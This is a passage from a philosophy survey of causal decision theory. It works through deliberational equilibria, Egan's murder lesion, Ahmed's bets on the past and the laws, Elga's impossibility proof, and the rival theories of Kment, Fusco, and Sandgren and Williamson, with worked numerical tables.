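| Stage | Darwin rule | Nash rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.438 | 0.684 |
| 3 | 0.438 | 0.185 |
| 4 | 0.438 | 0.810 |

He settles almost at once with the Darwin rule, but with the Nash rule he keeps overshooting and ends up swinging between about 0.13 and 0.83. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, notes that deliberation in separate steps can oscillate like this, but that shrinking the steps over time can ensure it converges. Continuous deliberation that seeks the good always converges in this problem.

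The swings depend partly on how utility is scaled. The Nash rule adds utilities to credences, so the man would take smaller steps and reach equilibrium if survival counted as 1 and the journey as 0.1. The Darwin rule depends on the choice of zero, since adding a constant to every utility brings the ratios closer to 1. The unit and the zero are both arbitrary, so it is hard to see how rationality could require the exact path that either rule produces. The equilibrium, however, is the same on every scale.

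Some problems have more than one equilibrium. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, describes an agent who may take one of three boxes. The amount of money in each box depends on an earlier prediction.

| | Predicted red | Predicted green | Predicted transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take red | 120 | 90 | 100 |
| Take green | 130 | 70 | 100 |
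| Take transparent | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Suppose she trusts the predictor so much that her credence in each prediction matches her credence in the act. If she starts with equal credences, red is worth 103 and the others 100. As she leans towards red, green becomes more attractive. She reaches an equilibrium with credences of 2/3 in red and 1/3 in green, where each is worth 110. But if she starts certain that she will take the transparent box, all three are worth 100 and she has no reason to change her mind. So the cells and her trust in the predictor don't determine the weights. Schwarz asks whether every such state of indecision is rationally acceptable, or only those an agent could reach by a suitable process, or only the best ones. Schwarz prefers the last answer. If "best" means having the highest expected utility, she should be undecided between red and green.

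The man in Damascus can adjust his credences in the cells by holding the book's accuracy fixed and recalculating whenever x changes, which is how Jeffrey thought people should update on uncertain evidence. Harper shows that this isn't always possible in games where each player works out the other's reasoning. In one of his examples, it would require a conditional credence of 1.2.

### When an agent may act

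In a 2012 article, Joyce argued that an agent should act on her expected utilities only if they take into account all the freely available evidence relevant to what her acts would cause. Otherwise she is like a blackjack player who asks for another card without looking at the one she has. Harper describes a supporting result by Skyrms, who generalised the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that an agent who can learn something for free before choosing should expect to do at least as well by learning it.

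The man's leaning towards Aleppo is readily available evidence about the book. Each time he takes it into account, his leaning changes and he has new evidence, until he reaches equilibrium. Joyce therefore holds that the man should act on the weights he has at equilibrium, which are 0.45 for "the book says Aleppo" and 0.55 for "the book says Damascus". The philosopher Frank Arntzenius goes further and holds that an ideally rational person is always in equilibrium.

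Armendt thinks causal decision theory needs neither requirement. It always evaluates acts correctly for the credences the agent has at the time. If something interrupts the man when x is 0.2, Aleppo is worth 6.4 and Damascus 2.6, so he should go to Aleppo. Deliberation takes time, and acting before equilibrium can be rational if more thought would not be worth it. Armendt expects Joyce to agree about such cases. As a shortcut, he suggests that an agent who can see that her options would tie at equilibrium should just pick one. In a problem like the one with three boxes, she must first rule out any option that would be worse at equilibrium, such as the transparent box.

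At equilibrium, Aleppo and Damascus are each worth 4.5. But once the man picks Aleppo and is sure he will go, Aleppo is worth 0 and Damascus 9. He can foresee that he will regret either choice. Arntzenius counts this against choosing in that way, but Joyce and Armendt do not. Joyce says the man should judge his pick by the information he has when he makes it, and that the pick can't change what is in the book.

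This reply works only if the man's pick is final. If he has picked Aleppo but can still turn back, his pick is further freely available evidence about the book, and by Joyce's own requirement he should start deliberating again.

### The Murder Lesion

Andy Egan (2007) used instability as an objection to causal decision theory. In his main example, Mary is wondering whether to shoot her rival, Alfred. She would be much better off if she hit him and much worse off if she missed. She is a good shot and fairly confident she won't shoot. But she knows of a brain lesion that tends to cause both murder attempts and bad aim, and most people who shoot have it.

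Joyce's version, in which Alfred is a despot, gives figures. Hitting him is worth 10, missing is worth −30 and not shooting is worth 0. One person in five has the lesion. Of these, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of the people without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit. If Mary starts with a credence of 0.2 in having the lesion, shooting is worth

0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2

and causal decision theory favours it. But out of every 100 people, 16 shoot with the lesion and 8 shoot without it. On the supposition that she shoots, her credence in having the lesion is therefore 2/3, and shooting is worth −16.7. Egan says it is irrational to choose an act that one "confidently expects will cause the worse outcome".

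Egan's companion example is about Paul, who can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Paul would like to live in a world without them but thinks only a psychopath would press the button. Lewis had accused evidential decision theorists of an ostrich's policy of managing the news. *Egan and Agents* argues that Paul would be just as ostrich-like if he ignored the news that he is probably a psychopath and would die. It also reports that informal polls of philosophers without training in decision theory strongly supported Egan's view.

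Armendt replies that Egan misstates the theory by describing it as "holding fixed our initial views" about what would cause what, when it uses the agent's current credences. Once Mary inclines towards shooting, she has evidence that she has the lesion, and by the theory she should not shoot. Armendt thinks Egan's intuition comes from stopping after this step. If Mary then inclines towards not shooting, she has evidence that her aim is good. Her credence in the lesion, given that she doesn't shoot, is only 4/76, and shooting is then worth 7.9.

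Joyce follows the deliberation to its equilibrium. If s is Mary's credence that she will shoot, her credence in having the lesion is (2/3)s + (1/19)(1 − s). When this credence is 1/4, shooting and not shooting are both worth 0. This happens at s = 9/28, or about 0.32. Joyce concludes that she may do either. He gives little weight to the intuition that she must not shoot, because psychologists have found that people make systematic errors when they evaluate acts. Schwarz similarly says that Paul should end up undecided about pressing the button and unsure whether he is a psychopath.

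These replies answer the charge that the theory requires Mary to ignore her evidence. They still allow her to shoot from equilibrium, even though she can foresee that she will then think she has probably missed. One can object to that permission without misstating the theory.

Others defend the theory by comparison with Newcomb's problem. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if Newcomb's problem doesn't refute causal decision theory, Egan's cases don't either. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* also relies on what causal theorists already accept about Newcomb problems. Someone who takes both boxes expects one to be empty but still thinks taking both was the better choice. Mary would not think this about shooting, so a causal theorist can accept two-boxing and still be uneasy about letting her shoot. *Intentions and instability* argues instead that Egan's objection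 fails if an agent's options are intentions.

The equilibrium also depends on how the agent treats risk. Solomon's *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* examines how dynamic deliberation interacts with risk aversion. It uses Lara Buchak's theory, in which an agent can give a chance of improving on the worst outcome less weight than its probability. For example, suppose Mary gives a chance p of such an improvement a weight of p². Shooting and not shooting then tie when her credence in having the lesion is about 0.13, and her equilibrium credence in shooting falls from 0.32 to about 0.13.

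### Paying for a coin toss

Suppose the man in Damascus can let a fair coin choose his city, and Death can't foresee how it will land. Tossing the coin is worth the average of the two cities:

0.5 × (8 − 8x) + 0.5 × (1 + 8x) = 4.5

At every value of x, at least one of the cities is worth 4.5 or more. Under causal decision theory, he should therefore never pay for the toss, however little it costs. Yet people who toss the coin survive half the time, compared with one time in ten for people who choose for themselves. Ahmed published a counterexample of this kind in 2014. *Cheating Death in Damascus* argues that it shows that causal decision theory's dependency hypotheses are "systematically impoverished".

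Joyce answers that the man would be paying for something he already has. At equilibrium, the man's credence that Aleppo would save him is 0.55, and his credence that Damascus would is 0.45, so either city seems to offer about as good a chance as the coin. But his credence that he will survive without the coin is only 0.1, because he expects to end up in whichever city the book names. The K-expectation formula doesn't use this figure. A causal theorist will say that it shouldn't, since the book is already written and one of the cities is safe. Adjusting the weights won't satisfy anyone who thinks the man should pay, because the theory gives the same advice at every x. Like a one-boxer, they object to using unconditional weights at all.

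### Levi's denial of credences in one's own acts

So far, the man has had a credence x that he will go to Aleppo. Levi argues in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that nobody can coherently deliberate about what to do while predicting what she will do.

One argument for this view, which Wolfgang Spohn also gave, starts from the fact that we often measure a credence by the odds at which someone would bet. Suppose the man can stake 1 on a bet that pays 3 if he goes to Aleppo. He can make sure of winning by going, so he only has to ask whether a net gain of 2 would make going worthwhile. His decision whether to bet therefore depends on how much he minds going, not on how likely he thinks he is to go. Levi and Spohn also argue that credences in one's own acts would be no use in choosing between those acts.

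*Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) rebuts many of the arguments for Levi's view and suggests theoretical uses for credences about one's own acts. According to *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction*, the disagreement is often about terminology. Levi's view is true if we define credences by behaviour, as Frank Ramsey did, but false under a trivial extension of Ramsey's model. The objection that such credences are useless looks weakest when someone has predicted the act, because the man's credence in going is then evidence about where Death is waiting.

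If Levi is right, P(K) becomes a problem for causal decision theory. The man's credence that the book says Aleppo was 0.1 + 0.8x, which has no value without x. He can't avoid the problem by choosing a weight directly, because if his credence that the book says Aleppo is 0.5 and he thinks the book is 90% accurate whichever city he chooses, then x = (0.5 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.5. To avoid having a credence in his own act, he must give up either the exact weight or the conditional credences of 0.9 and 0.1.

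Without a precise weight, he can say only that it lies between 0.1 and 0.9. Aleppo may then be worth anything from 0 to 8 and Damascus anything from 1 to 9, so the K-expectation formula doesn't rank them. This wouldn't matter in Newcomb's problem, where one act dominates. Jeffrey's formula still works in both problems, provided we treat conditional credences as basic instead of defining them by dividing one credence by another. It uses only the conditional credences, 0.9 and 0.1, and ranks staying in Damascus higher. Levi's view is therefore a bigger problem for causal decision theory than for evidential decision theory.

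If the man gives up the conditional credences, he could base the weight on other evidence, such as how often the book names Aleppo for people in his position. The weight would then stay the same while he deliberated, giving him a stable answer. But he would violate Joyce's requirement by ignoring the evidence his own leanings give him about the book.

He might instead treat a leaning as evidence about the book without predicting his act. If he feels drawn to Aleppo and thinks that Death's predictions are based on such feelings, he can raise his credence that the book lists Aleppo. This fits Joyce's claim that an agent's beliefs about her own acts play no part in justifying them, and Skyrms's formula contains P(K) but not P(A). But the man can no longer calculate the equilibrium as before. He would need to know how strongly his feelings correlate with the book's prediction, and the 90% figure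 measures only how often the book is right about where people go.

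## Infallible predictors and deterministic laws

An agent who faces a fallible predictor in Newcomb's problem gives some credence to every combination of act and state, including taking one box and finding it empty. If she is certain that the predictor is right, she gives that combination zero credence. If the past and the laws of nature determine what she will do, some combinations are impossible. Causal decision theory still needs a value for each act in each state.

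### Gaps in the average

Lewis's formula uses V(A and K), which is undefined if P(A and K) is 0. Suppose she thinks the closed box is as likely to be full as empty and is certain that the prediction is correct. Then

U(one box) = 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × V(one box and empty)

and the last term has no value, so neither does the sum.

Lewis ruled out such certainty. Rabinowicz quotes him as equating it with a "firm resolve never to change your mind no matter what", which Lewis found objectionable. If she allows one chance in a billion that the predictor was wrong, V(one box and empty) is 0 dollars, and taking both boxes is again better by 1,000 dollars. But if K entails that she takes both boxes, then taking one box in K is a contradiction. Nobody can rationally give credence to a contradiction, so the value of taking one box in K is undefined even if she is open-minded.

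Armendt's derivation of K-expectation needs the same assumption, but Fishburn's theorem is less restrictive, because it provides probabilities conditional on hypotheses with a credence of 0. An agent can therefore value taking one box given "one box and empty" although she is sure it won't happen. The hypothesis must still be consistent, because Armendt's test uses the value of A given (A and K), which makes no sense if A and K can't both be true.

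Joyce's supposition functions don't require the agent to have positive credence in the conjunction of an act A and a state K, since imaging can move probability to a world she is certain isn't actual. But if K rules out A, K's probability must fall to 0 when she supposes A, however confident she was of K. Causal theorists want supposing an act to leave everything outside the agent's influence as it was, but supposing A can't leave such a K unchanged.

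### A perfect predictor and a settled past

A predictor who never errs creates only the milder problem. The agent can be certain that the prediction is correct and still say that if it were wrong, she would take one box and get nothing. The state "empty" is consistent with either act, so dominance reasoning works as before. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, notes that some people who would otherwise take both boxes are tempted to take one when the predictor is certain to be right. Teddy Seidenfeld objected to giving in to that temptation, on the grounds that a tiny drop from certainty to near certainty shouldn't change what the agent ought to do.

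Sobel doubted that such an agent can deliberate. According to Sandgren and Williamson (2020) in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, he argued that she must regard a false prediction as possible to think of herself as free, while being sure that it isn't possible. This argument conflates what she is sure won't happen with what can't happen.

Deterministic laws do make some combinations of act and state impossible. Together with the complete state of the world at any one time, such laws entail everything that happens at every other time. So if K describes yesterday's state and the laws, she does the same thing in every possible world where K is true. Read literally, Skyrms's definition calls for cells like K, since the distant past and the laws are both outside her influence and help to determine her act. In practice she can use the states "full" and "empty", which determine what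 each act would pay but not what she will do.

Coarse cells don't remove the underlying difficulty. As Schwarz explains in *Decision-making under determinism*, an agent controls neither the past nor the laws, but the two together entail her choice. She therefore can't hold both fixed while varying what she does.

### Solomon's trilemma

Toby Solomon argued in 2021 that this difficulty affects any agent who thinks her choice might be predetermined, even if she doesn't care whether it is. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent can distinguish six states.

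| State | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Predetermined to take one, predicted one | 1,000,000 | impossible |
| Predetermined to take one, predicted both | 0 | impossible |
| Predetermined to take both, predicted one | impossible | 1,001,000 |
| Predetermined to take both, predicted both | impossible | 1,000 |
| Not predetermined, predicted one | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Not predetermined, predicted both | 0 | 1,000 |

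According to the argument for taking both boxes, she should weight the prediction by her unconditional credence because her choice doesn't influence it. Her choice doesn't influence what she is predetermined to do either, so the same reasoning applies to all six states. When she evaluates taking one box, the third and fourth states therefore keep their weight. But taking one box has no outcome in those states, so its expected utility is undefined. If the formula is partition-invariant, switching to other states can't make it defined.

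Solomon argues that a state about the future, such as "I will take both boxes", doesn't cause the same trouble, because the agent would make it false by taking one box. It therefore gets no weight when she supposes that she takes one. But she can't change a past and laws that together entail that she takes both. Treating decisions rather than acts as the options doesn't help, since she may be predetermined to make a particular decision.

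He describes three ways out. The first is for her to always deliberate as though her choice were not predetermined. That leaves only the last two states, so taking both boxes is the better choice, but she would be ignoring her evidence. Solomon remarks that God might have evidence incompatible with predetermination, but no mortal could.

She could instead give the impossible pairs no weight and share their weight among the other states. Suppose she scales up the other weights in proportion, is certain that her choice is predetermined, and considers the predictor 90% accurate. Then taking one box is worth 900,000 and taking both is worth 101,000. Solomon also considers a rule that splits the weight of each impossible pair equally between the two remaining states with the same prediction. This leaves her credence in a full box unchanged, so it always favours taking both boxes in the ordinary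 problem.

Even that rule conflicts with the reasoning behind two-boxing. Suppose someone has promised 2,000 dollars to anyone predetermined to take one box, and the agent is certain that her act is predetermined and has equal credence in each act. When she supposes that she takes one box, the rule gives "predetermined to take one" a weight of 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, so the expected bonus is 1,500 dollars. When she supposes that she takes both, the expected bonus is 0. Under the rule, she should now take one box for a bonus that her choice does not help to cause.

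The last response is to assign values to the impossible pairs. She asks what would happen if she took one box, even on the hypothesis that she is predetermined to take both, and accepts that the answer may describe a world where that hypothesis is false. Solomon thinks this is the most obvious reading of Lewis. It still supports two-boxing, but it requires her to give weight to outcomes she is certain she can't get. Arif Ahmed designed bets in which she loses money by doing so.

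### A bet on the past

The first bet comes from Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past*. In Kment's version, the agent is certain of determinism and must either raise her hand or keep it down. P is the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe, combined with the actual laws, entails that she keeps it down. Each act counts as accepting a bet on P.

| | P is true | P is false |
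|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | 10 | −1 |
| Keep hand down | 1 | −10 |

If she raises her hand, P is false and she loses 1. If she keeps it down, P is true and she wins 1. She knows all this before she chooses. But P is about the past and the laws, which she can't influence. If p is her credence in P, then

U(raise) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

U(keep down) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

and raising her hand is better by 9 whatever p is. Ahmed concludes that causal decision theory stands refuted, because it recommends a bet she is certain to lose over one she is certain to win.

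Deliberating for longer doesn't help her, though it might in Death in Damascus. As she becomes sure that she will raise her hand, p falls to 0, and she thinks she is accepting a loss of 1 to avoid a loss of 10. A committed causal theorist can defend this choice by pointing out that the table has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, where people who take both boxes also expect to end up poorer than people who don't. Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, leans towards raising the hand and doesn't consider the bet a serious challenge.

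The analogy is imperfect. In Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor, somebody could actually win the 1,001,000. Here, the 10 for raising her hand and the loss of 10 for keeping it down are both impossible given what she knows, and the whole advantage of 9 comes from these two outcomes.

### A bet on the laws

Schwarz finds Ahmed's other bet much more troubling. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, present it as the choice of a scientist who must end a paper by affirming or denying a system of deterministic laws, L. She has strong evidence for L, and her credence in it is 0.9. She cares only about writing the truth, which she values at 1, and values writing a falsehood at 0. Surely she should affirm L.

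Gibbard and Harper's formula gives a different result if we interpret its conditionals as Lewis does. On Lewis's ranking of worlds, the nearest world where she acts differently shares our past until shortly before the act, when a small "miracle" breaks our laws. If L is true, it would have been false had she given the other answer. So if she affirms L, denying it would also have been correct, and if she denies L, affirming it would also have been wrong. Suppose that her answer is independent of L, that she is equally likely to affirm or deny it, and that if L is false, it would be false whichever answer she gave.

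| | Affirming would be worth | Denying would be worth | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| L is true, she affirms it | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| L is true, she denies it | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| L is false | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Denying L dominates affirming it. Denying is worth 0.55 and affirming is worth 0.45. The difference always equals her credence that L is false, however small that credence is.

If she instead uses "L is true" and "L is false" as her states, affirming L is worth 0.9 and denying it 0.1. Williamson and Sandgren treat this as a puzzle about partitions, because Lewis's formula and the counterfactual formula were supposed to be two formulations of the same theory. If the conditionals follow Lewis's ranking, "L is true" doesn't specify what would happen if she gave the other answer, even though the laws look like ideal states because she can't influence them and they settle which answer is correct.

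### Why no partition satisfies both verdicts

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no set of cells or rule for supposing acts can give the attractive answer about the laws and still treat the past as causal theorists want. His proof covers every theory that values an act by averaging over worlds with credences revised on the supposition of that act, including those of Jeffrey, Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, Skyrms and Joyce.

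His agent faces two problems with the same credences and the same two acts, raising her hand and keeping it down. D is the proposition that certain deterministic laws hold, and her credence in it is above 1/2. H is the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that she raises her hand. In the first problem, raising her hand affirms D, keeping it down denies D, and she cares only about being right. In the second, she gets a large prize if H is true, and she also gets a small prize if she keeps her hand down. This is Newcomb's problem with the state of the world in 1900 in place of the prediction. Causal theorists would like her to raise her hand in the first problem and keep it down in the second.

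If D is true, H is true exactly when she raises her hand, so two combinations are impossible.

| Credences on the supposition that she | H and D | H, not D | Neither | D, not H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises her hand | a | b | c | 0 |
| Keeps it down | 0 | d | f | e |

In the first problem, raising her hand wins if D is true and keeping it down wins if D is false, so the desired verdict requires a > d + f. In the second, keeping it down must be better however large the large prize is. H therefore can't be more likely on the supposition that she raises her hand than on the supposition that she doesn't, which means a + b ≤ d. It follows that

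a > d + f ≥ d ≥ a + b ≥ a

and no number is greater than itself.

A related proof of Elga's shows that the agent cannot hold both the laws and the past fixed across her acts. Suppose her credence in D stays at 0.9 whichever act she considers. On the supposition that she raises her hand, every D-world is an H-world, so H has a probability of at least 0.9. On the supposition that she keeps it down, no D-world is an H-world, so H has a probability of at most 0.1. If she holds the laws fixed, then, the past must vary with her act. This result applies to every partition of Skyrms's or Lewis's kind, because each one determines a way of revising credences.

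Elga thinks she could reject either verdict, or the kind of theory his proof covers, but he finds each option unattractive. Someone who thinks laws are merely patterns in what happens might reject the first verdict and say that her choice does influence the laws. Cian Dorr's account of counterfactuals offers a way to reject the second. On that account, if she had acted differently, the laws would have been the same and the past would have been slightly different all the way back.

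Dorr's account gives the expected answers about both of Ahmed's bets, but Kment reconstructs the problem with a different bet. The agent bets, at the same odds as before, on whether the laws entail that she keeps her hand down, given the exact state the universe was *actually* in yesterday. That state is part of the proposition's content, so the proposition would have the same truth value even if the past had been different. As before, raising her hand is better by 9, and she is sure to lose.

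### Denying that she has a choice

Joyce, like Sobel, responds by restricting the theory's scope. He argues that if each state in a problem allows only one act, the agent is finding out what she will do rather than choosing it. According to Kment, Joyce thinks that in the bet on the past, an agent who is unsure whether determinism is true should evaluate the acts on the assumption that her choice isn't predetermined, and so should raise her hand. This is Solomon's first way out. In Newcomb's problem, Joyce can use "full" and "empty" as cells, since neither dictates the agent's act, and recommend taking both boxes.

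Sandgren and Williamson object that in many problems the agent has some choice, but not a completely free one. In one such problem, each of three states rules out exactly one act.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 100 (ruled out) | 0 | 0 |
| Act 2 | 10 | 0 (ruled out) | 10 |
| Act 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 (ruled out) |

Two acts are possible in every state, so the agent always has a choice. If she considers the states equally likely, the value of act 1 under the ordinary causal formula is 33.3, and the value of each of the others is 6.7. But act 1 never pays anything in a state where she can do it.

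Kment's objection concerns an agent who is nearly certain of determinism. She can bet on determinism, winning $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing otherwise, or bet on indeterminism, winning $1 if she is right and losing $1,000,000 if she is wrong. If she deliberates only on the assumption of indeterminism, she takes the second bet to gain a dollar. It is hard to accept that she should ignore the possibility she thinks most likely when a fortune depends on it.

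### Leaving out what would break the laws

Sandgren and Williamson keep Lewis's dependency hypotheses as cells but ignore some combinations of act and cell. In their example, Simone is sure that the laws are deterministic. She can accept a bet that wins her a car worth 10,000 dollars if H, a proposition about the past, is true, and loses her 10 dollars if it is false. Her credence in H is 0.99, but she knows that H and the laws together entail that she won't accept. The bet is worth 9,899.90 dollars by the causal formula. If H is true, "If I accepted, I would win a car" may be true as well, but she could win only in a world with different laws. Sandgren and Williamson therefore consider it wishful to accept on the basis of that conditional.

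Letting her deliberate to an equilibrium makes matters worse. If she is also sure that she will refuse only if H is true, her credence in H is 1 minus her credence in accepting. The two acts tie when her credence in accepting is 10,000/10,010, so she would end up 99.9% sure of accepting a bet she can only lose.

Their theory drops each pair that she knows would break the laws, then scales up the credences of the remaining cells. If N is the proposition that one of the cells that rule out A is true, then

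U(A) = Σ P(K / not N) × V(A and K)

where the sum covers the remaining cells. In the bet on the past, this leaves −1 for raising her hand and 1 for keeping it down. Simone's bet is worth −10. In the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem the theory drops nothing, because taking both boxes and finding a million breaks no law, so she should take both.

This is a version of Solomon's second way out, and it has the drawback he predicts. In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon doubts that the theory recommends taking both boxes in every Newcomb problem. One of Kment's cases supports this doubt. Suppose the agent is certain that the past and the laws guarantee a correct prediction and box contents that match it. The laws then rule out her taking both boxes if the opaque box is full and taking only one if it is empty. If she leaves out those two combinations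 of state and act, taking one box is worth 1,000,000 and taking both is worth 1,000.

Sandgren and Williamson leave open how sure an agent must be that a pair would break the laws before leaving it out. If she must be certain, then an agent who is only 99% sure that the past determines her act should raise her hand in the bet on the past. If high confidence is enough, she should keep it down, but it is not obvious where to set the threshold. They also suggest that she might leave out any pair she *knows* would break the laws.

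A more serious weakness concerns the size of the cells. Kment adds a coin to the bet on the past. Someone tossed it yesterday, with a 0.4 chance of heads, and the agent hasn't seen the result. Raising her hand wins 1 if P is true or the coin landed heads. Keeping her hand down wins 1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. Her credence in P is 0.5.

| | P, tails | P, heads | Not P, heads | Not P, tails |
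|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Raise hand | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Keep hand down | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She knows that P will be false if she raises her hand, so she will win only if the coin lands heads, which has a probability of 0.4. If she keeps her hand down, she will win if the coin lands tails, which has a probability of 0.6. Kment argues that Sandgren and Williamson's theory nevertheless favours raising her hand, since winning and losing are both consistent with the laws of nature whichever bet she takes.

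Applying their formula to pairs of acts and cells gives the same verdict. Their cells contain only the detail needed to determine each act's payoff, so the two "heads" columns form a single cell, which is compatible with both acts. Raising her hand is then worth 0.4/0.7 ≈ 0.57 and keeping it down is worth 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43. If she splits that cell by whether P is true, the formula drops two more pairs, and the values become 0.4 and 0.6, respectively. Extra detail in the cells did no harm in Lewis's own theory, but here it reverses the recommendation, so their theory needs a further rule about how fine the cells should be.

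Williamson and Sandgren acknowledge that their theory also fails to solve the bet on the laws, and they propose two additions to deal with it. The first is to allow impossible worlds, in which the laws and the past are as they are here but the agent does something they rule out. If the nearest world where she denies L is one of these, L would be true whichever answer she gave, so "L is true" and "L is false" can serve as cells after all. This also avoids Elga's proof, because the zeros in his table mark combinations that no *possible* world contains.

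The other addition uses only possible worlds and treats the bet as a bet on whether the *actual* world obeys L. Some versions of the case exclude that reading, so this approach also requires that the cells not depend on her act. The three-row table for the bet on the laws violates this requirement, because if L is true and she affirms it, she is in the first row, but if she had denied it, she would have been in the third. Kment objects that the combined theory solves Ahmed's two bets with unrelated devices, and that neither device helps with the coin.

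### Part evidential, part causal

Kment's own theory handles both bets with one principle: an agent should never consider worlds that conflict with facts she takes her decision to leave unaffected. His cells, which he calls background states, are maximally specific descriptions of *all* such facts, including the laws. Skyrms's cells leave out factors that are causally irrelevant to the outcomes, and Kment's don't. To evaluate an act A, she first assumes that A is compatible with the unaffected facts. Writing ◇A for that assumption and B for a background state, the formula is

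U(A) = Σ P(B / ◇A) × V(A and B)

Every background state that keeps some weight is compatible with A, so no term is undefined. If she is certain that the unaffected facts determine her act, A is compatible with them only if she actually does A, and the formula gives the same values as Jeffrey's. If she is certain that they don't, the assumption ◇A changes nothing, and the formula gives the causal values. If she is uncertain, each act's value is a weighted average of the two.

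In the bet on the past, she therefore keeps her hand down. In Newcomb's problem, she should take one box if she is certain that her act is predetermined, and both if she is certain that it isn't, whether or not the predictor is infallible.

For an agent who is unsure, the evidential part tends to win. Suppose she considers the two acts equally likely and the predictor 90% accurate, whether or not her act is predetermined. Let w be her credence that it is predetermined, given ◇A. Then

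U(one box) − U(two boxes) = 799,000w − 1,000(1 − w)

which is positive if w is above 1/800. She reaches that figure if her overall credence in predetermination is more than about 0.25%. If Solomon is right that no mortal can rule predetermination out, most people with these beliefs should take one box. Kment set out to respect the intuitions about both Newcomb's problem and Ahmed's bets, but with the usual payoffs his theory is close to a one-boxing theory.

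The values of the agent's options jump when she becomes certain that the past determines her act. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate. If she is sure that the past gives her act a chance of 0.9999, taking one box is worth 500,000 and taking both is worth 501,000. If she becomes sure that the past determines her act, taking one box is worth 990,000 and taking both is worth 11,000. Kment replies that her credences conditional on ◇A jump as well. That explains the source of the discontinuity, but someone who shares Seidenfeld's worry will still ask why she should use those credences.

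Kment's theory can even recommend that an agent deny laws she believes in. In one of his examples, a random device has picked one of three messages to be true.

| Message | Credence |
|---|---|
| L is true, and the past determines that she denies L | 0.6 |
| L is true, and the past determines that she affirms L | 0.1 |
| L is false, and nothing determines her answer | 0.3 |

Her credence in L is 0.7. Affirming L is compatible only with the second and third messages, so it is worth 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. Denying L is compatible only with the first and third, so it is worth 0.3/0.9 = 0.33. Kment accepts that she should therefore deny L, but someone who found it obvious that an agent should affirm the laws she believes in may not.

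### Laws as predictors

Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, defends a more orthodox causal theory by treating the laws as a predictor who is certain to be right. The states are whether D is true and what D predicts about the agent's act, and the agent can't influence either. In Newcomb's problem, Fusco recommends taking both boxes. She replies that Elga assumes the agent calculates with the same credences in both problems. Prizes affect what the agent expects to do, which is evidence about what has been predicted. The agent's credences can therefore start out the same in both problems and differ by the time she acts.

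Fusco illustrates this with someone who can stay in Hoboken or take a free bus to Secaucus. A reliable predictor has left her $10 in Hoboken if it predicted she would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it predicted she would go. If the predictor is certain to be right and her credence that she will stay is 0.75, staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75. Under Skyrms's dynamics she becomes surer of staying and ends up in Hoboken. Fusco's more permissive theory also lets her go to Secaucus, because going would look best once she was confident she would go.

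Suppose instead that a second predictor has put 20 dollars in her bank account if the prediction was Hoboken, and that 5 dollars are waiting in Secaucus whatever the prediction was. This is a Newcomb problem, and she should take the bus. With the same initial credences, she can rationally stay put in the first problem and take the bus in the second, although no single set of final credences supports both choices. Fusco thinks an agent can do the same with Elga's problems, ending up confident that she will raise her hand in one and keep it down in the other.

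When an agent faces both of Elga's problems at once, Fusco adds up the payoffs. Suppose the agent gets 1,000 dollars for keeping her hand down and k dollars for a correct answer about D, as well as the large prize if H is true. Keeping her hand down still dominates if k is 100, but not if k is 2,000, in which case she may raise it. Causal theorists need not object, because the combined problem no longer has the structure of Newcomb's problem.

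The reply shows that Elga's two verdicts needn't be inconsistent for agents whose credences change, but it doesn't explain how an agent can reach the first verdict while holding the past fixed. If H is equally likely on either supposition, then a + b = d in Elga's table. Affirming D is worth a, and denying it is worth d + f, which is at least as much. This holds for any credences, including those she reaches after deliberating. To favour affirming D, she has to hold the laws fixed and let the past vary with her act, but in the Newcomb problem she has to do the opposite.

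Elga mentions that we might suppose acts differently in different contexts, but sees no obvious rule for deciding which way of supposing to use in which problem, especially when one problem combines both. Fusco stays neutral about whether the past or the laws would have been different if the agent had acted otherwise, and regards this neutrality as an advantage.

Others expect the answer to come from the theory of counterfactuals. McNamara (2024) argues in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that causal decision theory itself isn't mainly at fault for the deterministic counterexamples. Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, similarly attributes some of the supposed problems for causal decision theory to accounts of subjunctive supposition.

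## Agents who predict one another

The state that matters to an agent may be another person's choice, and that person may choose by working out what the agent will do. Skyrms's rule seems easy to apply in a game, where he takes a player's states to be the combinations of acts that the other players might choose, since the player doesn't influence those acts. But the player may not know what credences to have in these states, and some philosophers deny that she should hold the other players' acts fixed if they reason as she does.

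### Prisoners who think alike

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two people who can't communicate each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gives a version with the sums of money from Newcomb's problem. Each prisoner can defect by taking 1,000 dollars or cooperate by leaving it behind, and each gets a million dollars if and only if the other cooperates.

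| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Defect | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

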